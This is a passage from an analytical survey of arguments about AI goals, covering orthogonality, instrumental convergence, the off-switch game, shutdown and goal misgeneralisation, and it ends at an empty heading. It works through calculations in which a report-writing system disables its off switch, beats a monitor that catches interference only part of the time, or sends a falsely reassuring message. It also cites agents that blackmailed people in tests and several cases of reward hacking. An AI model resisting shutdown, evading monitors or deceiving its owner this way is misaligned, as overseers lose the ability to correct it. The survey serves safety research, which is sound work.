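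Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and the first head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that the popular dystopian vision of AI is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He meant that people assume a smart computer will create its own goals and have its own will. For Etzioni, a machine has goals of its own only if it creates them, and being good at solving problems doesn't amount to creating goals. A route planner, for example, can get better at finding the shortest way to Leeds without creating a goal of its own.

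If Etzioni is right, nobody should expect a machine to acquire a goal it wasn't given merely by becoming more intelligent. But people can worry about AI without expecting that, because a goal somebody gave the machine may be enough to cause harm. It is also easy to make a problem-solving system act, since a programmer can turn a language model into an agent.

In an essay for the website Human Progress, a writer makes a related case using HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills crew members who plan to disconnect it. The writer thinks HAL's behaviour seems natural to viewers because, until recently, the only goal-directed things they knew were products of evolution. Evolution gave animals goals that persist from one situation to the next, and nearly all of those goals require staying alive. It also made people resist anyone who tries to change their goals.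 A chess program "wants" to win in a much weaker sense. Its goal covers a single game, or even a single move, and it doesn't resist being switched off just before it delivers checkmate.

The author takes a dangerous goal to be one that is "context-invariant", meaning the system keeps it in all circumstances, even against its maker's wishes. He says there is no reason to expect AI systems to develop such goals unless people breed them under blind natural selection. He recommends that developers give AI systems only conditional goals, such as doing a task while running and subject to further instructions. They might also set the reward to zero if a system resists shutdown.

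If intelligence ruled out stubborn goals, though, developers would not need these precautions. At most, the argument shows that a drive for self-preservation is avoidable. Developers would still have to prevent it, and the proposed penalty for resistance might not be enough, because training can only penalise what a person or program detects.

The author still sees dangers in AI. He says language models can slip into role-play that works exactly like deception, and he calls today's agents a "hot mess" that should not have unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account. He would probably ban AI systems that copy themselves, because copies that multiplied outside human control would undergo natural selection and might come to resist shutdown as weeds resist a gardener.

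### The biological argument

Some biologists and philosophers make a stronger claim, that only living things have goals of their own. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) derives this claim from the way a cell works. A cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and other large molecules. These take on their working shapes only in the right chemical surroundings, which the cell maintains by controlling what passes through its membrane. The metabolism also makes the membrane and the proteins that carry things across it, so each process in the cell depends on others that it helps to produce. Biologists call this self-manufacture *autopoiesis*.

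Jaeger and colleagues argue that a system organised like this has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep producing itself. It dies if it stops, so some things around it are good for it and others are bad, and its most basic standard for behaviour is that "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". They add that motivation comes from fragility, so a system that cannot perish or be damaged has no reason to act.

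On this view, a machine's purposes always come from outside it. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, grants that algorithms can have purposes and that some can select among tasks without human intervention, but he says they always act on somebody's behalf. People set a language model's task, even when it is as abstract as finding patterns in a huge body of text in order to complete phrases. In his view, making the model bigger won't change this, because agency depends on organisation, not size. Engineers keep a computer's software separate from its hardware so that the same machine can run any program, whereas in a cell the two are inseparable because the genes code for the enzymes that read them.

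This standard is strict about where a goal comes from but requires very little mental capacity. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets it, despite having no intentions or awareness, while the best chess engine in the world does not. Jaeger and colleagues therefore disagree with a definition of "goal" based only on behaviour, but like that definition, theirs does not require consciousness.

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque science foundation Ikerbasque, imagines a machine with its own goals as a robot whose skills fade unless it practises them, but which can overheat when it does. Because it would have to balance the two, it would not be indifferent to anything it did. If someone gave it a job, it might answer, "Isn't it better if I do it tomorrow?" A chatbot has nothing like this to balance,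 because its words don't affect whether the model that produces them stays intact.

In *The Value Alignment Problem*, Bruiger (2021) says that a true agent's only final goal is its own existence, but he admits that people pursue goals that seem independent of survival and sometimes contrary to it. A hunger striker's goal is surely her own, even if it kills her. Bruiger answers that human motivation is still rooted in bodily life. That may be true, but then a goal is one's own only in the sense that a living being holds it, whether or not it helps that being survive. The theory explains why the striker cares about anything, but not why a machine that cares about nothing couldn't pursue the same outcome just as persistently.

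Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, dismiss such questions of definition. They write that whether the chess engine Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether an AI really wants anything affects what people can predict about it. This is true of some predictions. Di Paolo's robot would turn down work to protect itself, and a system with no stake in its own existence would not have that reason to refuse. Other predictions hold under either definition, such as that a player who leaves a queen undefended against Stockfish can expect to lose it.

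If the biological argument is sound, no present AI has goals of its own in the sense that a bacterium does, and a future AI would have to be built very differently to have them. Jaeger predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will happen in a biological laboratory. This is somewhat reassuring. A machine with its own needs would also be a poor product. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it might decide that going to Mars was too risky and refuse.

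Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that machines without goals of their own are safe, and its defenders mostly don't claim that it does. Bruiger imagines someone giving Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, unlimited resources and commanding it to improve its chess by taking over the internet. He thinks this could cause an environmental and existential catastrophe, but he attributes it to "an insane human decision", not to a decision by Deep Blue. He also describes a less obviously insane case, in which nobody knows what the program is because it is a neural network, and people can control it only by containing what they believe to be its inputs and outputs. Jaeger wants public debate to focus on the dangers and opportunities of the narrow AI that exists now. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who rejects the idea that AI systems have a survival instinct,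 tells Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it were only playing a role.

Etzioni and Jaeger both deny that today's computers have wills, but Etzioni thinks intelligence can grow without autonomy. Jaeger counts "autonomously defining and adjusting goals" among the things that make intelligence general, so for him a machine that cannot do this isn't generally intelligent, however well it performs. The argument about absurd goals also relies on this idea.

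### Too intelligent for an absurd goal

In their essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), written for the magazine *Noema*, Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra argue that the idea of rogue AI rests on a contradiction. Archer is a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford. The fear, as they describe it, is that a model might pursue a harmless request so single-mindedly that it treats deception, blackmail or seizing resources as acceptable means.

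They say that older AI systems did carry out their tasks this literally. A chess engine works in a *closed world*, where its makers have fixed the goal and every situation it faces is a legal chess position. It never evaluates whether a game has a point or is worth winning, yet nobody suspected chess engines of going rogue.

A more general system has to cope with situations that its makers did not anticipate. Archer and Suhendra argue that this takes more than ingenuity in getting around obstacles. When a person's plans keep failing, she can ask whether she has met a series of technical problems or whether the plan itself makes no sense. They insist that this ability is "what pursuing a goal in the real world consists of", not an extra faculty. A truly general intelligence would therefore step back and clarify a command that was absurd or had become so. Archer and Suhendra find the imagined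 rogue AI contradictory because it is supposed to have general intelligence, and the power that comes with it, but lack this ability.

Mitchell makes the point less formally in Quanta Magazine. A person fetching coffee for a friend does not first try to accumulate all the world's resources, and Mitchell thinks it is a mistake to assume that an intelligent machine would.

AI agents have blackmailed people in tests and broken into other companies' systems. Archer and Suhendra take these incidents to show the limits of the models' generality. They describe language models as *plot extenders*, which do more than predict the next word because they carry forward a whole structured course of events that the preceding text has set going. In their view, a model uses concepts that people formed in dealing with the world, but it can only continue the plot from within. It cannot find the plot absurd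 and begin to question it, so it cannot take responsibility for the plot as its own. People can be equally thoughtless when they repeat inherited opinions or carry out other people's plans, but they are able to stop. Archer and Suhendra say that giving a model a body, tools or the ability to learn from outcomes does not by itself change this.

Suppose an AI agent is booking a trip to a conference and finds a notice that the organisers have cancelled the event. A human assistant would ask whether the traveller still wanted to go. According to Archer and Suhendra, a language model is continuing a story about booking a trip, and the natural continuation is to book it.

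This example also raises a problem for them, because a present-day model might well stop and ask. They could reply that asking is a familiar move in stories about assistants, so the model is still only extending a plot. But if every sensible question counts as part of the plot, it is hard to see what a model could do that would count against the theory. The theory is more useful for explaining how agents go wrong than for setting a limit on what they will ever do.

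Others describe the models similarly but do not consider them harmless. Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, compare modern AI to a Homeric epic that has grown to include vast practical knowledge and can narrate itself and act out its narrative on the world. This ability to act distinguishes an agent from a book. Powell, in *The Linguistic Foundations of “Agents on the Loose”*, denies that agents have intentions of their own, but attributes their behaviour to the openness of language and concludes that they "cannot be readily controlled by fiat".

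Archer and Suhendra still think AI is risky. Their essay is subtitled "But they still pose risks", and they say that the preoccupation with rogue AI conceals a real risk, which people can control. Their account of plot extenders suggests that this risk arises when a system can carry a plan forward competently but cannot notice that the plan has stopped making sense, and nobody else is checking. Their argument, if sound, would therefore rule out a fully general intelligence with an absurd goal, but not harm from a machine that is less than fully general.

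### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had made a more careful version of this argument a few years earlier, in the journal *Ratio*. In their account, the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could wipe out humanity, has two premises: superintelligent AI is possible and would be out of human control, and almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Together these seem to imply that a superintelligence could have a goal that conflicts with human existence, and that people could not stop it.

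Müller and Cannon argued that the premises use "intelligence" in two senses. The premise about control relies on general intelligence, the kind people have, while the premise about goals relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill in finding means to a given end. In their example, a machine that plays the board game Go needs only instrumental intelligence to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Instrumental intelligence doesn't let the machine consider whether some things matter more than winning, but general intelligence does. So a generally intelligent machine can reconsider its goal, and if the machine's intelligence is only instrumental, the argument doesn't show that it would escape human control.

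Müller and Cannon concluded only that this argument for existential risk from AI is invalid, not that there is no such risk. Their conclusion depends on whether a machine needs general intelligence in their sense to get out of control. Being far better than people at strategy, persuasion and breaking into computers might be enough, and these are all skills in finding means. In that case both premises could use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense, and the argument would be valid. To block this, they would have to show that nothing could become so good at finding means without also becoming able to judge ends.

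### The orthogonality thesis

The premise about goals comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it the *orthogonality thesis*. In his best-known example, a superintelligence whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns all matter, including people, into paperclips. The thesis implies only that such a machine is possible, not that it is likely, and a superintelligence with kind goals would be equally consistent with it.

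Etzioni's argument comes close to supporting Bostrom, because if intelligence doesn't bring goals with it, it doesn't bring good ones either. The HAL essay for Human Progress even uses Bostrom's word, saying that intelligence in itself is "orthogonal to goals and preferences". It reaches the reassuring conclusion that a superintelligence might have no overarching goals and do nothing beyond understanding things. Bostrom's thesis allows for that too, but it gives no reason to expect it of a machine that people have built to get things done.

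The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends the thesis against Müller and Cannon. He grants that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goal, and might write better ethics papers than any human. But he argues that being able to change its goal doesn't give it a motive to do so, even if its moral reasoning is faultless. If its only ultimate goal is to make paperclips, it will judge a change of goal by how many paperclips would result, and a change would usually result in fewer.

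The philosopher Peter Railton, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, suggested that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, a superintelligence without moral abilities would be unlikely. Dung replies that having moral abilities is not the same as having moral motives.

A different objection, which Dung attributes to Olle Häggström, tries to get from knowledge to motive. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that they are knowable, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Philosophers call this last claim *moral internalism*. A superintelligence would know the moral truths, so it would be motivated to act on them. These assumptions are not eccentric. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the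 foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. (Fewer probably hold both views, since Dung thinks believers in objective moral truth are more likely to reject internalism.)

Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction of what a clever machine will do. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could say all the right things and feel no inclination to act on them, but they deny that the professor would be making sincere moral judgments. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting."

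Dung also offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, where developers can currently train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward they choose, provided the reward is not too rare. The AI that circled in the boat-racing game, for example, became very competent at something pointless. He admits that nobody knows whether rewarding just anything could produce the ability to solve a wide range of real-world problems, and that it is harder to say what the final goal of a system trained in some other way would be. His comparison also treats the reward as the system's goal, which leaves out goal misgeneralisation.

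Dung's central argument relies on the claim that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it serves a goal the system already has. This is a weakness, as he partly acknowledges. Archer and Suhendra would reject the claim because they think questioning a goal is part of pursuing one, and people do seem to revise their final goals. Dung suggests that the final goals of humans may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't give up by reflecting on them. Or humans may differ from AI systems, whose final goals may come from a training process that is independent of their reasoning. Neither suggestion settles the matter, but Dung needs to show only that a superintelligence with bad goals is possible, while his opponents have to show that it is impossible.

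### A machine that cannot question its task

Archer and Suhendra's own description of language models weakens their claim that there is a contradiction. In their view, present models have increasingly general capacities but can't question a plan. If so, machines can already act with considerable competence in the world without being able to reflect on their plans. Even if this competence isn't truly general, as Archer and Suhendra could reply, a machine doesn't have to be truly general to do damage. Dung notes that an AI could plausibly overpower humanity if it surpassed people in a few strategically important areas, even if it weren't a superintelligence. We can't learn from the definition of "general" how far future machines' competence can grow before it requires reflection.

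If Archer and Suhendra are right about the models, people also lose a safeguard. Employers can give vague and sometimes foolish instructions because their employees will notice when an instruction has stopped making sense. Someone instructing a system that never notices has to foresee every circumstance in which the instruction would become harmful. A weak system of this sort is merely annoying because it soon gets stuck, but a capable one gets much further before anyone intervenes. So the inability to question a task, which Archer and Suhendra give as a reason not to call AI rogue, may make a capable system harder to steer.

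People would not necessarily have more control over a machine that could question its task. Bruiger points out that a true agent would weigh its programmer's goal against its own priorities and might decline it, and Di Paolo's robot might put off a reasonable job. People presumably want a machine that queries bad instructions and carries out good ones. Bruiger mentions a proposal by Russell with a similar aim, which would make AI systems uncertain about what people want so that they consult a human before doing anything that might go against it. Such a machine would have a reason to ask about an absurd order without needing a will of its own.

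## The view that a goal given by people is enough to make a system hard to steer

Russell wants machines to be unsure of what people want because he distrusts the usual way of building them, which is to give a machine a fixed objective and have it look for the best way to reach it. He, Bostrom and Omohundro argue that such a machine can become hard to steer without choosing a final goal of its own. People may specify the objective wrongly, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory did. Even a well-chosen objective can give a machine instrumental goals that nobody mentioned, such as keeping itself switched on.

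### Goals that leave something out

In one of Russell's examples, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the medical literature and come up with millions of compounds that might work. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because testing the compounds on everybody is the fastest way to find a cure. The people who made the request wanted a cure that didn't harm anyone, but they didn't say so because nobody would need to tell a doctor that.

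The real cases are smaller. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticises Russell's position but lists several of them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In one experiment, an agent's reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when it let go, so it learned to stand the red brick on end. As in the boat race, both agents learned to collect the reward without producing what the designers wanted.

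Thorstad doubts that failures of this kind will grow as the machines improve. He expects them when developers write a goal as a simple formula, such as maximising the time people spend watching videos, but he thinks a language model understands too much about people to make the mistake in Russell's story. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he admitted was far from the best, whether in the cancer case it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

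Thorstad is right that Russell's machine is far more literal than today's models. But a model's answer to a question about ethics is weak evidence of what the model will do many steps into a task. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation could probably have explained why that was wrong. Thorstad's better point is that an unintended goal may matter very little, as when a system puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that developers will build systems that give people's interests far too little weight, or that value something else enough to outweigh everyone's interests. He thinks nobody has shown this.

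### The chess robot and the unfinished report

Omohundro (2008) argues that a robot built to play chess will, without special precautions, resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anybody's safety. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble understanding why the robot would resist being switched off, although people in his audiences have stood up, red in the face, to object.

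Johnson and Verdicchio objected that the robot has no equipment to fight with. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that the robot's goal doesn't cover being unplugged. The designers of a chess program defined winning only for positions on a board. Pulling a plug is not a chess move, so the program cannot count it as good or bad, however much computing power it has.

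This seems correct about chess engines. Omohundro's robot is different because it also searches for actions in the world that lead to more chess. An AI agent is more like his robot than like a chess engine, because it can write a command that changes a setting on the computer it runs on as easily as one that searches for flights.

Bostrom (2012) generalised the argument beyond chess in *The Superintelligent Will*. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to reach a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people don't normally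 have a drive to fill in a tax return, but most of them do it because the trouble they would get into otherwise would interfere with their other plans.

Bostrom thinks that even a modest goal might lead a machine to acquire resources without limit. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking the count, using more and more resources. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the machine would have no reason to stop unless checking had a drawback or there was something better to do.

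To illustrate the argument, suppose that people give a system 1 point if it finishes a report and 0 if it doesn't, and that it picks the plan with the highest expected score. There is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will shut it down before it finishes. If nobody does, it has a 95 per cent chance of finishing. It can also disable its off switch, but the effort diverted from the report would lower its chance of finishing to 93 per cent.

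| Plan | Expected score | Expected score with a penalty of 0.2 for interfering |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Disable the switch | 0.93 | 0.93 − 0.2 = 0.73 |

Without the penalty, the system disables the switch, because only a finished report earns the point and the system can't finish one while it is off. It needs no will to do this, and the calculation gives no value to survival.

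With the penalty, the same system leaves the switch alone, so its resistance depended on an omission from the objective that people could correct. Any penalty above 0.075 would be enough here. The result also depends on the other numbers. If the chance of a shutdown were 2 per cent instead of 10, leaving the switch alone would score 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, and disabling it wouldn't be worth the effort even without a penalty. This is consistent with Omohundro's view, which predicted trouble only without special precautions.

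Getting the precautions right is harder than it looks in the table. If the system loses the 0.2 points only when a monitor notices the interference, which happens one time in three, the expected penalty is about 0.067. Disabling the switch then scores about 0.863, so the system disables it again. Somebody also has to decide what counts as interfering. The system could keep itself running by cutting a wire or by sending its owner a falsely reassuring message, and a penalty that covers only cutting the wire gives it a reason to send the message.

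Rewarding the system for being shut down causes a different problem. If it received 1 point whenever somebody shut it down, it would do better by provoking its owner into pressing the button than by writing the report, which it might fail to finish. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* sets out three requirements that designers want an agent to meet. It should shut down when somebody presses the button, it should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. A system that earns a point for being shut down would meet the first requirement but have a reason to violate the second.

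### The off-switch game

Russell's version of the chess-robot argument is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He and three colleagues then looked for a kind of objective that would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is.

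The robot can take an action at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the human always judges rightly, the action happens only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by keeping the off switch working.

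Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If $U$ is the value of the action to the human, and the human always judges rightly, then the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

In the example, waiting gains 6 compared with switching off and avoids a harm of 0.4 × 20 = 8 compared with acting at once. The advantage of waiting is the smaller of these two amounts, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

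A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision, because it expects 10 either way. If the human wrongly presses the switch one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. Now suppose the robot is uncertain, and the human also fails to press the switch one time in ten when she should. Waiting is then worth 5.4 − 0.8 = 4.6, which is still better than switching off.

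The robot also has to treat the human's decision as evidence about what is good for her. If it treats a shutdown as a random accident, it will never expect waiting to be better than both of its other choices.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think that a machine should always defer to people. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't simply make a robot as unsure as possible about what people want, because it would then know too little to propose anything useful. This loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, so the method may work least well for the most versatile machines. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and found that five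 statistics determine what the robot will do.

A more serious limit, acknowledged in the original paper, is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot that could learn this another way might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide by itself whether to act.

### When a machine would stop deferring

Russell saw this result as an important step towards what he calls "provably beneficial AI". The philosopher Sven Neth objects to the word "provably". His paper *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) shows that even a slight chance of a misleading answer can remove the reason to defer.

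Neth adapts Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. By the assistant's estimate, the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, she approves nine times in ten, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average. Asking her and doing as she says is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a point more than booking without asking.

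Now suppose that her answer is wrong with a small probability $\epsilon$, because the assistant mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. A wrong refusal loses a booking worth 45 on average, and a wrong approval produces one worth −5, so the value of deferring falls to

$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\,\epsilon\times 5 = 40.5 - 41\epsilon$$

This falls below 40 once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 per cent. At 2 per cent, the assistant would still let Alice give her opinion, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

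The robot choosing between +10 and −20 would keep deferring until the human was wrong about 43 per cent of the time. It would then switch itself off, since acting alone is worth −2. The assistant stops deferring much sooner because it was already confident that the booking was a good idea. A machine would therefore be hardest to stop when it was confident and wrong.

Neth accepts that the assistant is right to ignore Alice if her refusal is probably a mistake, provided that its initial beliefs about her are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from having to write down human preferences correctly, which they can't do. If deference depends on the machine's initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, and Neth sees no reason to think that this is easier.

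Neth's other criticism concerns learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Neth points out that following the rule exactly takes too much computation in general, so real machines will at best approximate it. A machine that assigns some probability to mishandling new information can have good reason to refuse some of it. Designers might also want machines that take special care to avoid the worst outcomes, and such machines sometimes avoid information too, because it could mislead them.

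These arguments show that a machine isn't guaranteed to defer to people, but Neth says they are compatible with the general approach of teaching machines what people want as they go along. A machine that is uncertain in the right way may still defer in nearly every case. This doesn't reassure Neth much, partly because he thinks misleading signals are common and partly because a single failure could be permanent. He uses another of Russell's examples, in which a plan stops climate change but turns the sky orange forever. A machine that was confident in the plan might carry it out without asking.

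### How much power a goal calls for

Most of the philosophers' criticisms are about the difference between a machine disabling its own off switch and a machine taking over. Thorstad separates Bostrom's thesis into several claims. Even if power would help with many different goals, agents with those goals may not pursue it, and those that do may not go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power but don't usually obliterate all their rivals, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people who live there.

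Bostrom's supporters can answer that the report system would rob the bank if that raised its score, since its objective contains only the report. They can add that Thorstad has scruples because of how he grew up, while a machine will have them only if people succeed in building them in. This answer is fair, but it makes the argument depend on what designers do, and the table shows that in a simple case they can change the outcome by adding one term. Thorstad asks for an argument that designers will fail badly enough to cause a catastrophe, and the convergence thesis doesn't provide one.

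In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers what people could predict about a machine if they knew nothing about what it wants. He imagines a rational agent with randomly selected basic desires and asks which choices its rationality alone makes more likely. He finds that the agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and keep more options open. He concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. The agent would not lean towards gaining resources or power except where doing so keeps options open, and getting rid of humanity might close some options by leaving the agent with nobody to deal with.

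Gallow's critics can point out that a real machine's desires won't be random. Gallow has replied that if random selection is the wrong way to spread probability over an unknown agent's desires, he would like to hear the right one. Finding it is difficult because developers select for both helpfulness and persistence at long tasks, which could push a machine in opposite directions when someone tries to switch it off. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and argues that no existing account supports the thesis.

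The best-known formal argument for convergence is a theorem that Alexander Turner and others published in 2021. They proved, roughly, that if one action leaves more futures open than another, it is the better action under at least as many ways of assigning rewards to those futures. Suppose, for example, that a machine can end up in one of four states, one of which is being shut down, and that only the final state matters. The highest reward falls on shutdown in a quarter of the possible ways to assign four different rewards to the states, so staying on is better in the other three quarters.

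Thorstad replies with an example he calls Dreamland. Designers replace the shutdown state with a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the machine can move between but never leave. With nine of these and the same three alternatives, three quarters of the arrangements favour Dreamland. If counting arrangements predicts behaviour, designers can easily get machines to enter what is effectively a shutdown state. But a clever machine would presumably notice that all nine states amount to being off, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it would do. Thorstad also observes that there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

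Part of the theorem survives this criticism, since it correctly describes a machine whose rewards people know nothing about. But it could not show how training distributes those rewards. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, by the same author as the theorem, had already called one of his early results linking power and convergence "a bit tautological", although he still expected something like the full claim to be true.

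In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute one item on Bostrom's list, the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its final goal. They argue that an agent can give up a goal without ever failing to take the means to a goal it has at the time. If on Monday the report system gives up its goal of finishing the report, it no longer has that goal on Tuesday, so it isn't irrational to leave the report unwritten.

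Dung's point about the paperclip machine applies here too. On Monday the system still judges its choices by how well they serve the report, so it won't drop that goal, whether or not dropping it would be irrational. Southan accepts much of this. He finds it plausible that AI systems will have preferences that preserve themselves, and says that the paper "has a narrow target", which is the attempt to derive goal preservation from rationality alone. This doesn't affect the choice between 0.855 and 0.93, because the system keeps the same goal whichever it picks.

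### Agreement with Samuel, and where it ends

Together, the criticisms weaken the prediction that machines will seize power much more than the claim that they can be hard to steer. Thorstad is glad to be paid every month and would count that as pursuing power to a small degree. By the same measure, a system that disables its off switch to finish a report pursues hardly any power, but its owner can no longer stop it.

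Both claims share a weakness, because the arguments and calculations behind them treat a machine as something that picks the plan with the highest expected score. Neth accepts this for the sake of argument, but he grants that nothing in the *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. A system that merely tends to finish its tasks might leave its off switch alone through habit, or disable it for reasons the calculations don't capture. The calculations show what a specified goal can lead to, but only observation can show how often that happens in trained systems.

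Samuel and Lewis could accept most of this. The cancer system and the report system both do the tasks people gave them, and neither has a will. Samuel would have called disabling the switch a subsidiary intention. Russell and Omohundro agree with Lewis that the remedy is better engineering.

They disagree with him about whether a machine's obedience to its instructions is reassuring. The owner gives the report system the same goal with or without the penalty, but she can stop it only when the penalty is in place. When the system disables the switch, it is still working on the report she asked for. She may not discover what she left out of the objective until she tries to turn the system off, and by then she can no longer use the switch to correct the mistake.

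## The view that training can produce goals no one specified

The report system in those calculations had the goal its owner gave it. Other researchers argue that training can leave a system with a final goal that nobody gave it, even when the reward is exactly right. They have shown something like this in small game-playing agents. The evidence from language models is harder to interpret, and a sceptic can object that even the game-playing agents only behave as if they had goals.

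### How the wrong goal can earn the full reward

The booking model that learned to choose the earliest flight earned the full reward because the earliest flight was also the cheapest on every practice trip. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this kind of ambiguity. Training is ambiguous between two goals if, throughout the training situations, the best ways to pursue one are exactly the best ways to pursue the other. The paper proves that such training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in new situations, but it does not show how often this would happen.

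The usual example is CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they weren't trained on. A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. If it is worth 10 points, an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end can both earn 10 points.

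| Where the coin is | Agent that heads for the coin | Agent that heads for the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| At the right-hand end | 10 | 10 |
| Halfway along, on a ledge off the direct route | 10 | 0 |

If every training level has the coin at the end, the two agents earn the same reward. CoinRun's designers rewarded the right thing, unlike the designers of the boat race, but the training included no level on which the two agents would score differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts the coin case with an experiment in which human feedback rewarded the wrong thing. The feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers.

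A few such levels may not be enough. Suppose one training level in a hundred has its coin on a ledge. The agent that heads for the right-hand end then averages 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 points, so training that accepts any score within 0.1 of the best possible could produce this agent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They propose replacing the fixed mixture of levels with an adversary, a program that keeps choosing the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The agent falls short by only 0.1 points on average but by 10 on a ledge level, so the adversary would keep moving the coin until the agent learned to follow it.

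In theory, an agent that does nearly as well as possible against a perfect adversary can't misgeneralise on any level the adversary could have chosen. In experiments, agents trained with current versions of the method misgeneralised less than ordinarily trained agents, but still did so sometimes. Developers using the method don't need to guess beforehand which wrong goal the agent might learn. But they must be able to train the agent in situations that tell the goals apart, with a reward that is correct there, which is easier in a maze than for an agent that handles other people's email.

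### The coin experiment and its successors

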